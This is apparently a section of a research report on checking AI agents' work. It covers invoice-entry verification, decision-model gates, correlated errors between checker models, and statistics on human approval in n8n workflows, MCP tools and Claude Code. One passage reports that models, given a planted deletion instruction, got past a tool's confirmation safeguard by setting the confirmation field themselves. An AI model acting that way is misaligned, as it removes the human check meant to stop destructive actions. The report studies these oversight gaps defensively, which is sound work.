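The phone-support gain appeared when GPT-4.1 played the customer but disappeared when a different model did, which makes the result less certain.

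Each check costs little. In the airline tests, the decision models added an estimated $0.0003 to $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0127 to $0.0231 for commercial language models in the same role, with similar success rates. With the checks, the agents also processed more input, up to 33 percent more in phone support.

In a single airline run with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the code contributed more than the decision model:

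| Check before each write | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every write sent back once, without examining it | 50% |
| Decision model only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Both | 72% |

But with a different agent, sending back every write helped as much as the full gate, so some agents may benefit mainly from a chance to reconsider.

On 260 proposed writes with known answers, the decision model caught 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and wrongly flagged two of the 159 correct ones. Of the 101 incorrect writes, 42 violated nothing that the compiled questions check, since the questions cover the airline's policy but not what the customer asked for. An invoice policy would have the same gap, because it can require row 14 to have an amount but doesn't include the correct amount.

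### Checking whether a value is true

Auto mode's permission check never receives the invoice, so it can't verify whether Northgate billed 1,840.00. Anthropic acknowledges that withholding tool results also prevents the check from determining whether the agent made up an identifier that the user never mentioned or got it from a real result.

A company could add a separate check for values. A second model, with no tools and no access to the first model's answer, would read the invoice and return only an amount, as in a typed handoff. Code would then compare that amount with the one in the row. The permission check could stay separate and still run without page content.

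In tests on other material, such a check caught most planted errors when it had the evidence. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) put a decision model between agents that worked together on mathematics and programming. It passed on work it judged good and sent doubtful work to a language model, which either accepted it or explained what to fix. The decision model caught 95 percent of the planted errors in mathematics and 91 percent in programming, with false alarm rates of 4 and 7 percent.

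Those tasks are easier to check than an invoice row because the checker sees both the problem and the work. The results are therefore relevant only to a check that also receives the invoice.

### Shared blind spots

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. If the scan is blurry, both may read the 4 as an 8, and their agreement would make 1,840.00 look confirmed.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found strong evidence that models share errors when grading texts such as essays and chatbot replies. They looked at how three language models had judged the cases where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts, compared with about 50 percent expected if the errors were unrelated. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent.

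This limits the benefit of the common arrangement in which a cheap model decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. Even with the best threshold for passing cases on, these combinations were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. They did cut costs, since the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) also finds that mistakes made by Jev alone are rare.

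*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found less overlap when it compared models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as checkers of agents' work. On average, their errors overlapped by 16 percent in research tasks and 21 percent in programming. The results don't necessarily conflict, because these figures cover all errors and the 96 percent covers only one model's most confident ones. Grading an essay also depends on conventions the models may not have known, whereas an invoice has one correct total.

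Using the same model to produce an answer and check it seems to be the weakest choice. In tests on medical image questions, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it, even when they weren't told where it came from.

The companies' designs answer part of the objection. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer is under less pressure to finish the task than the agent is. These measures make it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer, but both models can still misread the same digit.

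Suppose a company processes 240 invoices a month, the agent misreads 1 percent of the amounts, and a second model makes the same mistake on half of those. Both models would agree on about one wrong amount a month, and it would pass the check. Comparing the amounts with different evidence, such as the vendor's statement, would help more than having a third model read the same scan.

### What still goes to the employee

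Even with all these checks in place, some cases need someone who knows the business or can get more information:

| What the checks find | What the employee has to decide |
|---|---|
| Two readings of a blurry scan differ | Which amount is right, if necessary by asking the vendor |
| "Northgate Ltd" isn't on the supplier list | Whether it is the same company as Northgate Hosting |
| Two invoices have different numbers but the same vendor, date and amount | Whether there were two charges or one |
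| Every reading agrees on 1,840.00, up 39 percent from October | Whether the contract or someone at the company allowed the increase |
| The agent wants to send the memo to someone the request didn't name | Whether that person may have it |

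## How often people review workflows in practice

Many workflows include no human approval step. The largest count comes from n8n, an open-source platform where people build workflows by connecting nodes. One node might receive a form, another call a language model and a third send an email. Users can publish their workflows as templates. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analyzed 6,003 public templates that contain a language model and found a human approval step between the model and an outside action in 167 of them, or 2.78 percent.

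### Following a model's output to an action

A template is a file that lists the nodes, their settings and the connections between them. The researchers' program first labeled nodes by type: those that call a model, those that act on an outside service (by sending an email or writing to a database, for example), those that handle workflow logic and those that wait for a person. It then followed the connections forward from each model node for up to six steps, looking for an outside action, and recorded the nodes in between.

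A template can contain several such paths but gets only one label. If any path includes a human approval, the whole template is labeled as having one. Otherwise, the program looks for a path with workflow logic. If there is none, it looks for a path with neither.

| Between the model and an outside action | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval on at least one path | 167 | 2.8% |
| Workflow logic only | 2,509 | 41.8% |
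| Neither | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No outside action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No model node that the program could trace | 372 | 6.2% |

An approval matters less when the model's output never reaches an outside service. Of the 4,268 templates where the output does reach one, 3.9 percent have an approval.

Workflow logic can be a step that checks nothing, such as a condition that sorts emails by topic or a step that splits the model's answer into fields. An invoice workflow that puts the amount in the right column and then emails the result would fall in the 41.8 percent, even if no step tested the amount.

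For error handling, the program traced backward from each error setting until it reached a model, a tool or another error handler, and counted the setting only if it reached a model first. Of the 6,003 templates, 1,829 had some error handling, but only 684 had any tied to a model's output. Most of it retries a failed step or lets the workflow continue. These settings respond to visible failures, such as malformed text that the next step can't read, but not to silent errors like the misread 1,840.00. Continuing after a failure can even add a silent error if the next step accepts an empty amount.

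### How far to trust the count

The program counted an approval only when it found a dedicated approval node or a phrase like "wait for approval." Words such as "review" and "confirm" weren't enough, because they often describe the content of a task.

This may have missed some approvals. n8n's *Production AI Playbook*, a guide for people who build workflows, explains that the ordinary Slack, Gmail and Microsoft Teams nodes can send a message and wait for an answer, so a program could mistake such a node for one that only sends a message. n8n added a dedicated approval step for an agent's tools only in version 2.6, according to its *New human-in-the-loop capabilities add fine-grained control*, so older templates couldn't include it. In replies to that announcement, users describe building approvals by hand from general-purpose waiting steps.

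Tang and colleagues inspected 200 templates by hand and found the labels correct. If they chose the 200 at random and recognized every form of approval, the true share of templates with an approval step is unlikely to be much above 4 percent. If they applied the program's strict definition, they would have missed the same approvals the program did.

People can also review a result outside the workflow. One template in the study has a model write replies to incoming emails and saves them as Gmail drafts. Someone presumably reads each draft before sending it, but the template has no approval node. However, the labeling rule can make human control look more common than it is, since a template with one approved email and one unapproved database entry counts as having an approval.

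The bigger limitation is that the files are templates rather than workflows in use. Many are demonstrations, and a company may add or remove approvals when it adapts one to handle real invoices. A template that a thousand companies use counts the same as one that nobody uses. The files also can't show whether a reviewer read anything before pressing the button. The 2.78 percent therefore reflects how people design the workflows they publish, and the rate in companies could be quite different.

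### Approval is usually off by default

The count is probably low in part because people who build workflows have to add the approval step themselves. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, read the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. In 32 of them, including n8n, ordinary tool calls run without an approval step unless someone turns one on.

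Tool developers often don't require confirmation either. An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools, which can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, have no confirmation step of their own. Some developers leave it out because they expect the application to handle it, while developer kits leave it to whoever builds the application. Some tools do require confirmation, but only through a setting that the model can fill in itself. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction to delete a note, without mentioning this setting, and models that attempted the deletion got past the safeguard in 127 of 169 cases.

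The study then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the tool could run with no enforced human approval. Including seven closed-source applications lowers that share to 47.5 percent.

If every application prompted the user about each tool that its maker had not marked as read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But because so many makers don't mark their tools, prompts would also appear for 82.6 percent of the harmless tools that a program had wrongly flagged as destructive, up from 32.5 percent. The extra prompts would give people more reason to stop reading them.

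### An approval with three outcomes

Tang and colleagues examine two templates with human review in detail. The simpler one is an exercise that Sarvia wrote for the *Production AI Playbook*. Someone submits text through a form and chooses Slack or email for the review. A model improves the text, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer, who can click a button to approve or reject it. The workflow then sends approved text to publication and rejected text to a separate path. If nobody answers in time, it notifies a manager.

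The third outcome is that the time limit expires without an answer. n8n then resumes the workflow with no decision attached, so the next step has to check that an answer exists before reading it. A workflow without this check could treat a missing answer as approval. n8n suggests a limit of two to four hours for routine approvals and 24 hours for strategic ones. For internal processes, it considers not sending the safer default.

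The same design would suit the email at the end of the invoice task. If the employee is away on Monday, the approval request could go to a colleague, and the memo would stay unsent until someone approved it. But this would check the figures only at the final stage. n8n advises including the original input in the request, which here would mean the invoices or at least links to them.

### An invoice tracker that asks about exceptions

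The second template is much closer to the running example. Han's *Automated Invoice Payment Tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB* records invoices and payment receipts in a database:

1. Someone uploads a file to Slack, and character-recognition software turns it into text.
2. Claude extracts fields such as the vendor, invoice number, currency and amounts.
3. Code cleans up Claude's answer and puts the numbers in a standard format.
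4. The workflow looks for duplicates among the new files and archives the ones it drops.
5. It searches the database for the same invoice number. If that isn't enough, it uses the total and the dates.
6. From this comparison, it decides whether the file is a new invoice, a full or partial payment, or a case for manual review.

A file goes to manual review if the currencies don't match, the payment is larger than the amount due or the match is ambiguous. The workflow then sends a Slack message and waits. The reviewer can approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it.

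The tracker has no browser stage and writes no memo, so it corresponds mainly to the spreadsheet stage. Its steps also run in a fixed order, whereas the agent in the running example chooses its own. Its main advantage over reviewing all 24 rows is that the employee answers only the questions that need their judgment, such as whether two similar records are the same invoice. Database formulas calculate the totals and amounts due, so the model can't get that arithmetic wrong.

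But the rule would miss the misread Northgate amount. NH-2071 is a new invoice number, the currency is right and nobody has paid yet, so the workflow would save an unpaid invoice for 1,840.00 without human review. When a receipt for the correct 1,480.00 arrives, it will look like a partial payment with 360.00 still due, and someone might pay the rest. The rule would catch the opposite error, but only after the payment. If the invoice were for 1,840.00 and the model had read 1,480.00, the receipt would exceed the amount due and go to manual review.

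Tang and colleagues point out that these checks find malformed, duplicate and inconsistent results but don't fully validate the data against the original invoice. For the budget task, the tracker would also need to flag large changes from the previous month and compare the printed total with its parts. The second would be easy to add, because Han's database already calculates the total from the subtotal, discount and tax.

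The tracker's approval buttons also illustrate the counting problem. They use a general-purpose step that waits for a web request, so a strict search could miss this kind of approval.

### Agents that companies already run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found much more human involvement with deployed agents. The study drew on interviews with 20 teams and survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Finance and banking was among the most common fields. In 68 percent of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied on people to evaluate the output.

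These figures and the 2.78 percent measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. An intervention may just be the user's next instruction, and the evaluation includes testing during development. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. Many of them probably came from the researchers' professional networks. The data are from 2025, and agents can now work for much longer without help.

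An arrangement described in the interviews would improve Han's tracker. At two of the companies, one of which prepares insurance approvals, a second model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts review the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Pan and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the random sample reveals, but it gives experts a chance to find errors that trigger no rule, like Northgate's.

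Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 73 percent of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Claude classified each action without seeing the rest of the run or any later review. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, while finance, sales and customer service each accounted for a few percent at most, so the averages are weak evidence about office work.

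Approval rates for the big office agents don't appear to be public. The most detailed figures on how people respond to individual requests come from Claude Code.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic published these figures in August 2026:

| Behavior | Share |
|---|---|
| Action prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active command-line users who have written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
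| Users who have ever switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts switched off | 25% |

A standing rule lets the agent run a certain type of command without asking. Anthropic reports that 5 percent of these rules allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code, making these rules nearly as permissive. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of staff also allowed every command beginning with "python."

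In the invoice task, an employee might approve the entry in row 14 and allow all further edits to the workbook to avoid 23 more prompts. That permission could also cover October's figures, which the agent has no reason to change.

The 97 percent approval rate covers only the prompts that people received. It excludes sessions with prompts switched off and commands that a standing rule allows, so people looked at a much smaller share of the agent's actions than the rate might suggest.

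Experienced users give fewer approvals but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's earlier data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does before it stops. Users most often interrupted to add missing technical context or correct something.

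Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but the data don't show how many problems users noticed too late. Watching also works better in programming, where a failed test can alert the user. An employee watching the agent fill in 24 rows would have to compare each amount with the invoice as the agent entered it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

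Anthropic also compared sessions under manual approval with sessions under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode.

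The comparison doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and sessions in one mode may be flagged more often than in the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 involved serious harm and were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the rate of harm was the same. If manual sessions were flagged more often instead, the comparison could understate the benefit of auto mode.

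Users also chose their mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious. A model rather than a person judged the harm. Harmful sessions that the safety systems didn't flag are missing from the data.

A stronger test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count harm in all the sessions. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers avoids these selection problems and supports the same conclusion, but it counted approvals of a single staged command rather than actual damage.

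### Inattention or harmless requests

Anthropic interprets high approval rates as a sign that people approve by reflex, while n8n advises that if a reviewer approves 99 percent of a workflow's outputs, the step can probably run on its own with occasional spot checks. Both interpretations lead to fewer approval prompts, but following n8n's advice is safe only if the reviewer was paying attention.

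An approval rate alone can't settle this when bad requests are rare. Suppose two reviewers each receive 10,000 prompts, of which 20 are dangerous:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions stopped | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Harmless actions rejected | 282 | 297 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

The numbers are made up, but people do reject harmless actions, perhaps because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds.

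There is good evidence that most requests are harmless. For example, OpenAI's automated reviewer rarely denied requests that users had approved. There is also good evidence that people are inattentive, since Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Both explanations are probably true, because people who have approved a hundred harmless requests have little reason to read the next one closely.

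A company can't tell them apart without knowing which requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues knew because they had written the scenarios themselves. They found that people with the shortest prompt approved 91.7 percent of harmless requests and 55.0 percent of unsafe ones. If one request in 100 had been unsafe, the overall approval rate would have been 91.3 percent. If people had also approved every unsafe request, it would have been 91.8 percent, a difference too small to notice in a usage report.

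In a running workflow, the best substitute is to have someone else recheck a random sample of approved actions against the original evidence. Approval rates by level of risk would also help, because attentive reviewers should reject more of the risky requests. It would also help to know how long each decision took and whether the reviewer opened the source. None of these is conclusive, since a long pause may only mean that the reviewer stepped away.

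*Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting the whole approach. Recording which one occurred would also make figures such as the rejection rate for plans easier to interpret.

Suppose the employee in the invoice task has approved 99 percent of the rows and the company wants to drop the handoff review. It could first have a colleague compare 300 randomly chosen approved rows with their invoices. If all 300 are correct, the error rate among approved rows is probably below 1 percent. At 24 rows a month, collecting 300 would take more than a year, so a small company would have to decide with much less evidence.
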